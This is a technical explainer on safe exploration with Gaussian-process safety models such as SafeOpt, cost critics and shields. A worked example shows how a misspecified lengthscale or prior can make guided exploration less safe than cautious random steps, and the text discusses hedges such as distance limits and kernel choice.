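# How a wrong safety model makes guided exploration unsafe, and how to hedge against it

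## How an agent uses a model to decide where it is safe to explore

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error when some trials can do harm. A robot that tunes its own controller must try untested settings, and a few will make it fall. A clinician looking for a better way to electrically stimulate an injured spinal cord must test new stimulation patterns, and some will cause pain. The usual remedy is a safety model, which uses the measurements so far to predict whether an untried action is safe. In guided exploration, the agent chooses its next action only from those the model predicts are safe.

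Safe exploration therefore depends on the model, and every safety model relies on assumptions, such as how fast safety changes from one setting to the next or how a machine responds to a command. If the truth lies outside what those assumptions allow, the model is misspecified and the confidence it reports is unjustified. The agent can then be confidently unsafe, meaning that it acts dangerously while its model estimates the risk to be below the permitted limit.

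### A threshold and a place to start

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gave the problem a form that many later papers have kept. An unknown function $f$ assigns a value to each decision in a finite set $D$. In round $t$ the agent picks a decision $x_t$ and receives a noisy measurement of $f(x_t)$. Every pick must satisfy $f(x_t) \ge h$, where $h$ is a threshold set by the designer.

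The agent must satisfy the safety constraint in every trial. Ordinary constrained optimization requires this only of the final answer and tolerates bad trials along the way. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with settings where a single bad trial can crash a robot or injure a patient. In those settings, the agent has no tuning phase in which it can violate the constraint and learn from the mistake.

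The agent also cannot start from nothing, because its first pick could be disastrous. It therefore begins with a seed set of one or more points already known to be safe. From there, the agent can only infer that other points are safe by assuming that similar decisions have similar results. The safety model has to specify how similar the results are, and over what distance.

SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui and colleagues built for this problem, uses a single function $f$ as both the reward to maximize and the quantity that must stay above $h$. That suits the spinal-cord case, where a weak muscle response is both useless and a sign of a bad electrode setting, but it suits a robot less well, because the fastest gait may break one of its legs. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) fits separate models to the objective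 and the safety constraint. Certification works the same way in both cases, so $f$ will stand for the safety function from here on.

### Gaussian process regression

SafeOpt's safety model is a Gaussian process (GP), which models an unknown function by giving a mean and a standard deviation for its value at every input. A GP's prior has two parts. The prior mean $m(x)$ is the value expected at $x$ before any measurement, and most papers set it to zero. The kernel $k(x,x')$ specifies how similar the function's values at $x$ and $x'$ are expected to be.

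After $t$ measurements, the mean and variance at any input $x$ are

$$\mu_t(x) = m(x) + k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}(y - m_t)$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_t(x)$$

Here $y$ is the list of measured values and $m_t$ is the prior mean at the measured points. $K_t$ holds the kernel between every pair of measured points, and $k_t(x)$ holds the kernel between $x$ and each measured point. $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

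The mean formula adds to the prior mean a weighted sum of the differences between the measured values and the prior's predictions. Measurements at points similar to $x$ get more weight. The variance formula subtracts the uncertainty removed by the measurements from the prior variance $k(x,x)$. Far from all the data, the mean and variance return to their prior values.

The measured values $y$ do not appear in the second formula, so the standard deviation depends on where the agent has measured but not on what it found there. A run of alarming readings changes the mean but leaves the standard deviation unchanged unless someone re-estimates the kernel.

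The most common kernel is the squared exponential,

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the lengthscale, the distance over which similarity fades. Suppose the prior mean is zero and the agent has made one noise-free measurement, with the value 1. One lengthscale away, the GP gives a mean of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.80. Now double the lengthscale and look at the same point again. The mean is 0.88 and the standard deviation 0.47. The mean minus two standard deviations has gone from −0.98 to −0.06, and the agent has not learned anything new. The extra confidence came entirely from the designer's choice of $\ell$.

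The choice of kernel family matters too. The squared exponential allows only functions that are smooth to every order. Matérn kernels, the other common family, have an additional parameter that sets how rough the function may be. (Anyone who copies a lengthscale from a paper should check the formula first. The monograph *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) writes the squared exponential without the factor 2, so its parameter is larger than $\ell$ by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Zhang and colleagues put the parameter in front of the squared distance, so that a larger number means a shorter lengthscale.)

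To decide whether a point is safe, the agent uses a confidence band, $\mu_t(x) \pm \beta\,\sigma_t(x)$, where the width multiplier $\beta$ is the number of standard deviations on each side of the mean. At a single point, two standard deviations on each side cover about 95% of a normal distribution. A safe explorer needs a wider band, because the band has to contain the true value at every point in $D$ and in every round at once. It is hard to find a $\beta$ that achieves this without stopping exploration altogether.

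### One round of SafeOpt

At the start of round $t$, SafeOpt computes the band at every point from the measurements so far. It then intersects this band with the bands from all earlier rounds, which leaves an interval with lower edge $\text{low}_t(x)$ and upper edge $\text{up}_t(x)$. The interval at a point can therefore shrink from round to round but never grow. If a new band does not overlap the earlier ones, the intersection is empty. This can happen only when some band was wrong, and the published algorithm has no step for handling it.

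Next comes the certified safe set $S_t$. SafeOpt takes each point $x$ that it had already certified and asks how far the function could fall between $x$ and a neighbour $x'$. The answer comes from the Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how steeply the function can change: for any two points, $|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,d(x,x')$, where $d$ is the distance between them. The neighbour joins the set if it would be safe even in the worst case:

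$$\text{low}_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$$

With a safety threshold of $h = 0$, a Lipschitz constant of $L = 2$ and a lower confidence bound of 0.6 at $x$, SafeOpt certifies every point within 0.3 of $x$ as safe. If the function can change twice as steeply as $L$ assumes, the guarantee holds only within 0.15.

SafeOpt chooses each measurement from two kinds of points in the certified safe set. Expanders are points that might enlarge the set. If the value at an expander $x$ turned out to be as high as $\text{up}_t(x)$, at least one point outside the set would pass the test above. Maximizers are points that might be the best, meaning their upper edge is no lower than the highest lower edge anywhere in the set. A point can be both. SafeOpt measures the expander or maximizer with the widest interval, adds the result to the GP's data and begins the next round.

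As an example of that rule, suppose the decisions lie on a line from 0 to 1, with $h = 0$ and $L = 2$ as before. The interval at 0.5 runs from 0.6 to 1.0, so the certified safe set reaches from 0.2 to 0.8. The interval at 0.75, close to the edge of that set, runs from 0.1 to 1.3. Both points are expanders and maximizers, and SafeOpt measures at 0.75 because the interval there is three times as wide. In general, it looks for the point where the model is most uncertain among those certified safe. Such points tend to lie near the boundary of the safe set, where a wrong certificate also does the most harm.

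Sui and colleagues also describe a more aggressive variant, which certifies a point when the lower edge of that point's own band lies above $h$, without using the Lipschitz constant $L$. Fiedler and colleagues report that such variants have been particularly popular in robotics. The designer no longer has to guess $L$, but then only the kernel limits how far from the data a point can be certified.

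### What the guarantee assumes

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt measures only safe points and, after a finite number of rounds, finds a decision within a chosen tolerance of the best one it can safely reach. The designer picks the failure probability $\delta$. If a better region lies beyond an unsafe valley, no algorithm that advances by certified steps can get there, so Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt only with the best decision reachable from the seed set.

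The theorem needs every point in the seed set to be truly safe, and it needs $L$ to be at least the true Lipschitz constant. The noise must have mean zero given everything that happened before, and it must stay within a known limit. The function $f$ must be fixed, with randomness only in the measurements. The most awkward requirement is that the designer must know an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm and compute $\beta$ from it.

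The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm measures how complex a function is relative to a given kernel. It grows when the function takes large values and when it changes quickly. If a function is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, $f = \sum_i a_i\,k(\cdot,x_i)$, its squared norm is $\sum_i\sum_j a_i a_j\,k(x_i,x_j)$. For example, under the squared exponential kernel, the smallest possible norm for a function that equals +1 at one point and −1 at another is 1.5 if the points are two lengthscales apart, 2.3 if they are one lengthscale apart, and 4.1 if they are half a lengthscale apart. The same drop in safety therefore has a low norm under a short lengthscale and a high norm under a long one, so a bound on the norm can only be interpreted once the kernel is fixed.

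The assumption is mild in one sense. Sui and colleagues note that on a finite set of decisions, with a sufficiently rich kernel, every function has a finite norm. But the algorithm needs a numerical bound on that norm, which Fiedler and colleagues call very difficult to derive from reasonable prior knowledge. They write that, to the best of their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of thumb for $\beta$ instead. Such an implementation may behave well, but the theorem no longer covers it. Assumptions of this type remain standard in the wider field. For example, *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization* (2026), on a related method without the safety constraint, also assumes a bound on the norm.

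In the 2015 paper's synthetic test, Sui and colleagues drew 100 random functions from a GP on a 50-by-50 grid and ran SafeOpt on each for 100 rounds from many different safe starting points. SafeOpt very rarely measured a value below the threshold, whereas GP-UCB, a standard method that ignores safety, did so regularly. These results are encouraging, but the functions came from the kind of process that SafeOpt assumes, which Sui and colleagues say was intentional.

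The two tests on real data also gave the model a well-informed prior. One used film ratings, with the mean rating as the threshold and a prior fitted to other users' ratings. For one viewer, the seed was *Return of the Jedi*. SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold, while GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. The other test used recordings from rats with spinal injuries, and its kernel came from experimental data on 351 stimulations. The paper therefore supports the claim that guided exploration stays safe when its prior is about right, but it was not designed to test a bad prior.

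### Cost critics and shields

In SafeOpt, a decision doesn't affect the conditions of the next round. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards as it moves through an environment, an action changes the state the agent faces next. An action can be harmless now and still make an accident unavoidable ten steps later, so the safety model has to predict consequences over time. Two other components are commonly used for this.

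A cost critic is a learned function, usually a neural network, that predicts the future safety cost, or the chance of failure, of an action. The designer defines a cost signal, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The critic then estimates the total cost if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and afterwards follows its current policy, the rule by which it picks actions. After each step the agent takes, training moves the estimate for $(s,a)$ towards the cost just incurred plus the critic's estimate for what comes next. The agent can then refuse actions whose predicted cost exceeds a limit, or penalize them during learning. Unlike a GP, a basic cost critic gives no standard deviation with its estimate. It returns a single number, and the agent can't tell from it whether the estimate is based on a thousand similar experiences or none.

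A shield blocks or replaces any action that, according to a model of the environment, could break a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield before learning starts, from a rule in formal logic and a simplified model of how the environment can respond. It treats the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move that the model permits. The shield allows only actions after which the agent can still avoid a violation, whichever of those moves the environment makes. It can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. The paper's running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second and has to stay open for at least three seconds, so the shield forbids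 opening it once the level is above 93 litres. This limit is correct as long as the inflow never exceeds 2 litres a second.

### Three errors and a comparison

A GP, a cost critic and a shield work quite differently, but they can fail in the same three ways. The first is a wrong prior, where the model starts with false assumptions about untried points. For example, the version of SafeOpt that certifies by the band alone will certify all of $D$ before the first measurement if the prior mean is 3 units above the threshold, the prior standard deviation is 1 and $\beta = 2$. The second is misjudged smoothness, where the lengthscale is too long, or the bound on the norm or on the steepness is too low, so the agent generalizes too far from each safe result. The third is shifted dynamics, where the model was right when someone built it but the environment has since begun to respond differently.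 SafeOpt cannot correct for this because its certified safe set can only grow.

The natural baseline for judging how dangerous guided exploration is would be cautious random exploration, in which an agent has no safety model and takes random steps of a small, fixed size from points already known to be safe. The agent picks one of these points, moves a short distance in a random direction, measures, and adds the new point to its list if the result is above the threshold. The random actions of ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, can land anywhere. Choosing a step size still requires an assumption about how quickly safety can change, but every step stays within the same short distance of a known safe point. With a wrong safety model, an agent can judge a point safe even when it is far from anything the agent has measured, which is roughly why guided exploration can do worse.

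The suspicion that deliberate exploration may be worse than random exploration goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems in the field. Its section on safe exploration criticizes common methods that act at random, or that treat unexplored actions optimistically, because they make no attempt to avoid danger. It suggests that methods that follow one exploration plan over a long time could do even more harm, since "a coherently chosen bad policy may be more insidious than mere random actions".

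The paper offers no experiment to support this conjecture, which is about long-range exploration plans, not safety models. The same section recommends models as one remedy, because an agent with a model can check in advance whether an action would take it out of the region known to be safe. In a later section on changed conditions, the paper warns that safety checks that rely on trained systems may fail silently when the data differ enough from the training data. Neither passage considers a misspecified safety model that steers the exploration itself. Such a model's mistakes would point the same way, because one set of assumptions underlies all its choices, and they could go unnoticed, because the risk estimate that should reveal them depends on the same assumptions.

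## When guided exploration does worse than random steps

A guided explorer with a wrong safety model can break the safety limit on its first trial, even when small random steps would have been harmless. An example with one adjustable setting, simple enough to work out by hand, shows where the extra danger comes from.

### A lengthscale three times too long

Suppose a machine has a single setting $x$ between −2 and 2, and its true safety is $f(x) = \cos(\pi x/2)$. The safety threshold is 0, so the machine is safe only when $|x| \le 1$. The agent doesn't know $f$ beyond one exact measurement, $f(0) = 1$. It models $f$ using a GP with a prior mean of zero and a squared exponential kernel with a variance of 1. It certifies points using only the GP's confidence band, with a width multiplier of $\beta = 2$, and no Lipschitz constant.

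With a single noise-free measurement of 1 at $x=0$, the GP formulas reduce to

$$\mu(x) = k, \qquad \sigma(x) = \sqrt{1-k^2}, \qquad k = \exp\left(-\frac{x^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

The agent certifies $x$ when $k - 2\sqrt{1-k^2} \ge 0$. Moving the square root to the other side and squaring gives $k^2 \ge 4(1-k^2)$, so $k^2$ must be at least 0.8. Since $k^2 = \exp(-x^2/\ell^2)$, this means

$$|x| \le \ell\sqrt{\ln 1.25} \approx 0.47\,\ell$$

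With a lengthscale of 1, which is about right for this function, the agent certifies everything within 0.47 of the seed. At the edge of that set the true safety is 0.74, well above the threshold. With a lengthscale of 3, it certifies everything within 1.42, and at that edge the true safety is −0.61. The agent can't yet tell which lengthscale is more accurate, because it has only one measurement, and a single measurement is equally likely under every lengthscale.

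The standard deviation grows with the distance from the seed, so the two edges of the certified region are its most uncertain points, and they are equally uncertain. Suppose the explorer picks the right one. With a lengthscale of 3, the model predicts a mean of 0.89 there and a standard deviation of 0.45, which puts the threshold two standard deviations below the mean. A normal variable falls that far below its mean with probability $1-\Phi(2)$, or 2.3%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. (*Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (2024) uses the same conversion but writes the multiplier as $\beta^{1/2}$, so its values of β may not be directly comparable with those in other papers.) The true value is 3.4 standard deviations below the predicted mean, so the trial is certain to fail even though the model's estimate of the risk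 is only 2.3%.

A second agent uses the same wrong model but picks its trial uniformly at random from the certified set. The unsafe part of the set runs from 1 to 1.42 on each side, so the trial fails with probability 0.42/1.42, or 29%.

A third agent ignores the model and takes random steps of at most 0.5. Its first trial is always safe, because the true safety within 0.5 of the seed is at least 0.71. Its second is also safe, because two steps can't take it more than 1 from the seed. The third trial is the first that can fail, with a chance of 1 in 144. To fail, the agent must start from the newest of its three known safe points (1 in 3), it must have reached that point from its first new point rather than from the seed (1 in 2), and the three steps together must take it more than 1 from the seed (1 in 24).

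The original version of SafeOpt would have avoided this accident if the designer had given it the right Lipschitz constant. The cosine never changes faster than $\pi/2$ per unit, so a measurement of 1 at the seed certifies only the points within 0.64. But this version replaces one assumption about smoothness with another. With a constant less than half the true one, it would also certify points past 1.

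### Why guidance makes the error worse

The gap between 29% and 100% comes from how the two agents choose where to go. They share the same model and certified set, and most of that set is safe. The errors are all near the boundary, where the model has extrapolated furthest, and that is where the guided explorer goes. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives a related warning about its own certificate, which also uses two standard deviations. The certificate applies to a point drawn independently at random, but the algorithm chooses its points deliberately, and these may be unsafe more often.

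Selection does harm on a given trial only if the GP's prior is also wrong, though. If the prior is correct, the 2.3% is the true probability given the data, and an agent that chooses based on that data can't make it worse.

 

*Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong, 2024) proves a safety theorem for this type of explorer. The theorem assumes that the GP quantifies its uncertainty correctly at every width of the band. That assumption is false in the cosine example, so selection leads the agent to the points where the stated risk is most wrong. Learned cost critics have a similar weakness, because an agent that looks for low predicted cost tends to find the critic's underestimates.

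The next trial shows that the errors don't average out. Suppose the agent survives the accident at 1.42, adds the reading of −0.61 to its data and keeps the lengthscale at 3. With a lengthscale this long, the GP can only fit the steep drop to the right of the seed by predicting a steep rise to the left. It now predicts a safety of 2.26 at $x=-2$, with a standard deviation of 0.41, and puts the risk there at less than 1 in 30 million. Of the points certified safe, this is the most uncertain, so the agent tries it next. The true safety at −2 is −1, the lowest value the function takes.

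All the certificates share one wrong lengthscale, so their errors are not independent. If they were, with a 2.3% chance of failure on each trial, two failures in a row would be very unlikely. Machines in a fleet can share the same error. If 100 identical machines use guided exploration from the same seed with the same model, all 100 fail on their first trial. With uniform picks from the certified set, about 29 would fail, and with random steps of at most 0.5, none would.

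The agent can't detect the problem from the width of the confidence band either, because the width doesn't depend on the measured values. The trial at 1.42 cuts the standard deviation at −2 from 0.60 to 0.41, and would have done so even if the reading had matched the prediction. Refitting the kernel settings would help in this example, since the two readings together are about 80 times as likely under a lengthscale of 1 as under a lengthscale of 3. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* describes refitting during exploration as the state of the art. But here the agent gets evidence for a shorter lengthscale only from the first accident.

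Guided exploration also travels further than random steps, which partly cancel out. If random steps are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, the typical distance from the start after $n$ steps is $\sqrt{n/12}$, so it takes about 12 steps to reach a distance of 1. A guided explorer keeps heading for the edge of the region it has certified as safe, and each safe reading there can push the edge outwards. Guidance is meant to do this, but if the safety model is wrong, the agent reaches the dangerous region sooner and goes further into it.

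### What random steps assume

A designer can misjudge a random explorer's step size just as badly as a guided explorer's lengthscale, so a fair comparison should multiply both by the same factor. Tripling the step size from 0.5 to 1.5 makes the first trial unsafe a third of the time, whereas tripling the lengthscale from 1 to 3 makes it unsafe every time.

| How the agent picks its first trial | Furthest it can go | Chance that the trial is unsafe |
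|---|---|---|
| Guided, lengthscale 1 | 0.47 | 0% |
| Guided, lengthscale 3 | 1.42 | 100% |
| Uniform pick from the set certified with lengthscale 3 | 1.42 | 29% |
| Random step of at most 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Random step of at most 1.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| Random step of at most 2 | 2 | 50% |

An agent that takes each random step from where the last one ended, moving at most 0.5 at a time, leaves the safe region after 16 steps on average. Going back to known safe points helps, but the agent still can't tell when it is close to the boundary. Once its known safe points are spread evenly over the safe region, half of them lie within 0.5 of a boundary, and a step from one of those crosses it a quarter of the time on average, so one trial in eight is unsafe.

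A guided explorer with a lengthscale of 1 does much better. Its first two trials are at 0.47 and −0.73, where the true safety is 0.74 and 0.41. After these it certifies everything from −0.92 to 0.85, almost nine-tenths of the safe region, without an unsafe trial. After two steps, the random agent has found only three individual points to be safe.

Cautious random exploration also assumes the agent can get back to its known safe points. This is easy when each trial is a fresh setting on a machine, but a robot that has rolled into a crater may not be able to return.

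### Experiments with a random baseline

The crater comes from a simulation with a random baseline in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016). A rover moved one metre at a time in one of four directions on a 120-by-70-metre map of real Martian terrain, and it failed if it tried to climb a slope steeper than 30 degrees. The paper's algorithm, SafeMDP, used a GP of the terrain's height to decide which moves were safe, and it sent the rover only to places from which it could certify a safe way back.

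SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without an unsafe move, but two baselines failed. The random explorer attempted an unsafe move after some exploration. The other baseline went wherever its uncertainty was highest, with no safety limit. Its movement model treated the ground as flat, so it counted every place on the map as reachable and crossed the edge of the crater.

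This is good evidence that a well-tuned guided explorer beats random moves on one map, but it doesn't test a badly tuned one. Turchetta and colleagues say they had to tune the GP's settings to get both safety and useful exploration, and they settled on a lengthscale of 14.5 metres. They don't report what the rover would have done with a lengthscale of 40 metres.

*Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) comes closer to comparing guided exploration with random steps. It tested four SafeOpt-type explorers, all with β = 2, against an evolutionary algorithm that ignored safety. The evolutionary algorithm produced new trials by mixing the coordinates of two earlier ones and sometimes adding a small random change. Each method had 100 trials per run, over 20 runs, on two mathematical test functions with two inputs each.

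The guided explorers generally made fewer unsafe trials than the evolutionary algorithm. The exception was modified Safe-UCB, which made a great many on the function with several peaks. It certifies points by the band alone and then tries the one with the highest upper edge. Modified SafeOpt certifies points by the same rule and with the same β, but it made no unsafe trials on that function when it started from ten safe points around two of the peaks. The two differ in how they choose among certified points, which suggests that selection can matter as much in practice as it does in the cosine example. But here the more optimistic rule caused the unsafe trials, not the rule of measuring where the model is most uncertain.

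Kim and colleagues conclude that the blind algorithm "did not perform that badly". Its random changes were small, but it was not a cautious explorer, because a trial that takes one coordinate from each of two distant parents can land far from both. The guided explorers that used a Lipschitz constant had an advantage, because Kim and colleagues computed the constant from the true function. They warn that a smaller constant could lead to more violations.

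A poor safety model may also be no better than none. In *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization*, Uchida, Hamano and colleagues (2024) tested a rule that rejects a candidate if the nearest point tried so far was unsafe. In the first experiment, adding this crude rule to an evolutionary search did not significantly reduce unsafe trials.

Other papers study misspecified explorers, but they compare them with other guided explorers. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) ran SafeOpt on a function whose RKHS norm was 5. With the norm's upper bound set to 1, SafeOpt made unsafe trials, and with the bound set to 25, it was so cautious that it missed the optimum. The paper compared SafeOpt with the algorithm it proposes, which estimates the norm from data. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) attributes most of its method's violations to poorly chosen GP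 parameters, and its baseline is also a guided explorer.

None of these experiments compares cautious random steps with guided exploration that uses a wrong safety model. The cosine example proves that guided exploration can do worse, but it doesn't show how often this happens on real machines. Finding out for a particular system requires running the comparison on that system.

### When each side wins

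In the cosine example, the guided explorer's first trial is unsafe for any lengthscale above 2.1. Below 2.1, guidance is the better choice for any agent that has to explore most of the safe region. A designer with good data from similar machines and many trials to run should therefore prefer a guided explorer. Small random steps are better when the lengthscale is a guess, a single failure would be very damaging, and a modest improvement close to the seed is enough.

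The danger from a long lengthscale is greatest at the start, when the agent has too little data to contradict it. A simple hedge is therefore to let the model choose the direction but limit how far each trial can be from the nearest point already measured as safe. With the same wrong lengthscale of 3 and a limit of 0.5, suppose the agent measures at 0.5 and then at −0.5 and finds both safe. The three readings show how sharply the function bends, and the edge of the certified set falls back from 1.42 to 0.93, inside the true safe region. The agent has corrected most of the error without having an accident or refitting the kernel.

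The limit has to be short enough to be safe, so the designer still needs some idea of how quickly safety can change. The limit also slows exploration when the model is good. With a lengthscale of 1, it would have ruled out the explorer's second trial, which was 0.73 from the nearest measured point.

Uchida and colleagues' own algorithm, safe CMA-ES, takes a similar approach. It draws candidates at random and pulls each one back to within a certain distance of a point that proved safe. It sets that distance by using a GP to estimate how steep the safety function is. On problems with five inputs, it made no unsafe trials in over 75% of runs. With 20 inputs, it made some early on for two of the four test functions, which Uchida and colleagues attribute to a GP fitted to too little data. In a second set of tests, the median number of unsafe trials was zero on every function, but on the hardest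 one the search took almost twice as many trials as its competitors. A distance limit that comes from the model can thus fail in the first few rounds, so a fixed limit is safer until the agent has enough data to estimate one.

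## Choosing the prior: kernel and lengthscale

A distance limit contains the damage from a bad prior, but the designer still has to choose the prior. For a GP, that means choosing a prior mean, a signal variance (the prior variance $k(x,x)$ at a single point), a kernel family and a lengthscale. An overconfident prior makes the agent certify unsafe points, whereas an overly cautious one only slows it down.

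### Which direction is dangerous

A signal variance that is too small or a lengthscale that is too long makes the model overconfident, as Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out. The machine from the cosine example, which is safe only within 1 of the seed, shows by how much. Suppose the prior mean is zero, the prior standard deviation is $s$ and the kernel is squared exponential. After one exact reading of 1 at the seed, the agent certifies every setting within a distance of

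$$\ell\sqrt{\ln\left(1+\frac{1}{\beta^2 s^2}\right)}$$

With $\ell = 1$, $s = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, this distance is 0.47. If the designer sets $s$ to a third of that value, the distance grows to 1.09, and the agent can fail even though its lengthscale is right. If $s$ is three times too large, the distance shrinks to 0.17, which requires extra trials but does no harm.

The prior mean has little effect close to a reading, where raising it from 0 to 1 moves the edge of the certified set only from 0.47 to 0.54. Far from all data, though, a prior mean more than $\beta s$ above the threshold is enough to certify a setting, so the designer should rule this out before the first trial. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* similarly warns that the GP must be configured so that distant, unexplored states stay classed as unsafe, while a reading at the boundary still removes enough uncertainty for the safe set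 to grow.

That method also relies heavily on the lengthscale. Its version for discrete maps expands the safe set using a Lipschitz constant, as SafeOpt does. Its version for continuous spaces drops the constant and certifies safety by the band alone, so it relies on the lengthscale to limit expansion. The two assumptions are closely related, because a function with an RKHS norm of at most $B$ under a squared exponential kernel with $s = 1$ has a steepness of at most $B/\ell$. Tripling the lengthscale therefore cuts the permitted steepness to a third. The method can also lower $\beta$ by 1% at a time when the agent gets stuck, down to a set minimum. If the lengthscale is already too long, each reduction makes the agent even less cautious.

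The kernel family matters too. The two common Matérn kernels, Matérn-3/2 and Matérn-5/2, allow functions with only one or two derivatives, and similarity fades faster at short distances under them than under the squared exponential. With a lengthscale of 1 in the cosine example, the agent certifies settings within 0.32 of the seed under Matérn-3/2, 0.38 under Matérn-5/2 and 0.47 under the squared exponential. The experiments below show that choosing the roughest kernel doesn't always keep the agent safe, even though it makes the agent the most cautious in this example.

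### Why the best-fitting lengthscale can be too long

Designers usually take the lengthscale from the data. By far the most common method, according to Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, is to maximize the marginal likelihood, the probability density of the readings under a given kernel. Its logarithm is

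$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(y-m_t)^\top C^{-1}(y-m_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|C| - \tfrac{t}{2}\log 2\pi, \qquad C = K_t + \sigma_n^2 I$$

The first term penalizes kernels under which the readings would be unusual, and the second penalizes kernels that allow many different functions. A long lengthscale makes neighbouring values almost equal, which shrinks the determinant $|C|$ and raises the score as long as the readings are similar. A cautious agent's early readings usually are similar, because it takes them close together.

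Capone and colleagues warn that with few data, short and long lengthscales can both fit the readings. The likelihood then has a broad, flat peak, and the true lengthscale may be well below the one that maximizes the likelihood.

The cosine machine is an extreme case. Suppose the agent has noiseless readings of 1 at the seed and 0.951 at a setting of 0.2. The likelihood is highest at a lengthscale of 4.1, about four times too long, but the readings are only 2.5 times as likely under it as under a lengthscale of 1. An agent that adopts the best fit ignores how weak this evidence is. With $\beta = 2$, it certifies every setting from −2 to 2, although half of that range is unsafe. A guided explorer goes next to −2, the most uncertain of these settings, where the model predicts a safety of 1.31 with a standard deviation of 0.17, but the true value is −1. With a lengthscale of 1, the agent would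 have certified only the settings from −0.77 to 0.83 from the same readings, and all of them are safe.

Refitting after an accident favoured the short lengthscale, but here, before any accident, it favours a lengthscale even longer than the original wrong one. One more safe reading, at −0.2, would have prevented this, because readings on both sides of the seed show the function's bend and bring the best-fitting lengthscale down to just under 1. An agent should therefore not refit its kernel until it has readings on both sides of the seed along each input.

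### Accurate predictions with overconfident intervals

More data doesn't help if the kernel family is wrong, and the usual accuracy measures may not reveal the problem. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, tested this on two simulated systems. In both, the controller had a linear model of the process and used a GP to learn what that model left out. The first system had two state variables, and the linear model left out the square of one of them. The second system was three connected water tanks with adjustable valves.

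For each kernel, Tonini and colleagues measured coverage, the share of test points that fell inside the model's nominal 95% intervals. For the first system, they also reported R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. They call the squared exponential kernel the RBF (radial basis function) kernel.

| Kernel | R², polynomial system | Coverage, polynomial system | Coverage, tank 1 | Coverage, tank 2 | Coverage, tank 3 |
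|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBF | 0.91 | 34.0% | 99.6% | 54.3% | 97.1% |
| Matérn-5/2 | 0.76 | 74.5% | 99.5% | 93.6% | 100.0% |
| Matérn-3/2 | 0.55 | 27.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 1.00 | 100.0% | 94.8% | 81.5% | 88.1% |

On the polynomial system, the RBF kernel predicted well, but its uncertainty estimates were much too small. Its typical error was 0.23, while its average predicted standard deviation was 0.04. Matérn-5/2 was less accurate but had more than twice the coverage. A designer choosing by either accuracy or marginal likelihood would have preferred RBF, whose marginal likelihood was about 200 times higher.

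The likelihood was highest for the degree-2 polynomial kernel, which matched the true function. So the likelihood can identify the right kernel when it is among the candidates, but among wrong kernels, a higher likelihood doesn't guarantee intervals with better coverage. Adding a Matérn-3/2, periodic or linear kernel to RBF didn't improve coverage either, which stayed at 34%.

The ranking partly reverses in the tanks. Matérn-3/2, the worst of the four on the polynomial system, covered at least 99.9% of test points in every tank, whereas RBF did well in two tanks and failed in the third. No kernel in the table is reliable everywhere. A rougher kernel is a reasonable default when the designer knows little about the function, but its coverage needs checking separately for each quantity the GP predicts.

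Approximating the GP can also reduce coverage. Exact GPs become slow as data accumulate, so many systems summarize the data with a small number of representative points. In a separate comparison on the polynomial system, an exact GP and an approximation with 10 representative points each covered 90% of test points, but an approximation with 20 points covered only 5%. On the tanks, using 20 or more points kept overall coverage above 94% and cut the time per query from 66.5 seconds to about 0.03 seconds.

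Tonini and colleagues recorded no safety violations in 12 rounds of exploring the polynomial system, even though coverage was poor at first. Coverage stayed at 37% for the first three rounds, while the training set grew from 100 to 700 points, and rose to 100% in the fourth. The certified safe set grew by about 28% over the 12 rounds.

There are several likely reasons for this. An interval can miss the true value on the harmless side, or at a point far from any limit. The controller also had protection beyond its GP. It stayed close to a linear controller known to be stabilizing, and it checked at each step that an energy-like quantity would fall even under the worst error within a confidence band of ±2.54 standard deviations. So low coverage doesn't prove that the agent will have an accident. But the safety guarantee depends on the band being valid, and Tonini and colleagues list underestimated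 variance as a danger. One simulated system without accidents is weak evidence that an agent can ignore that danger.

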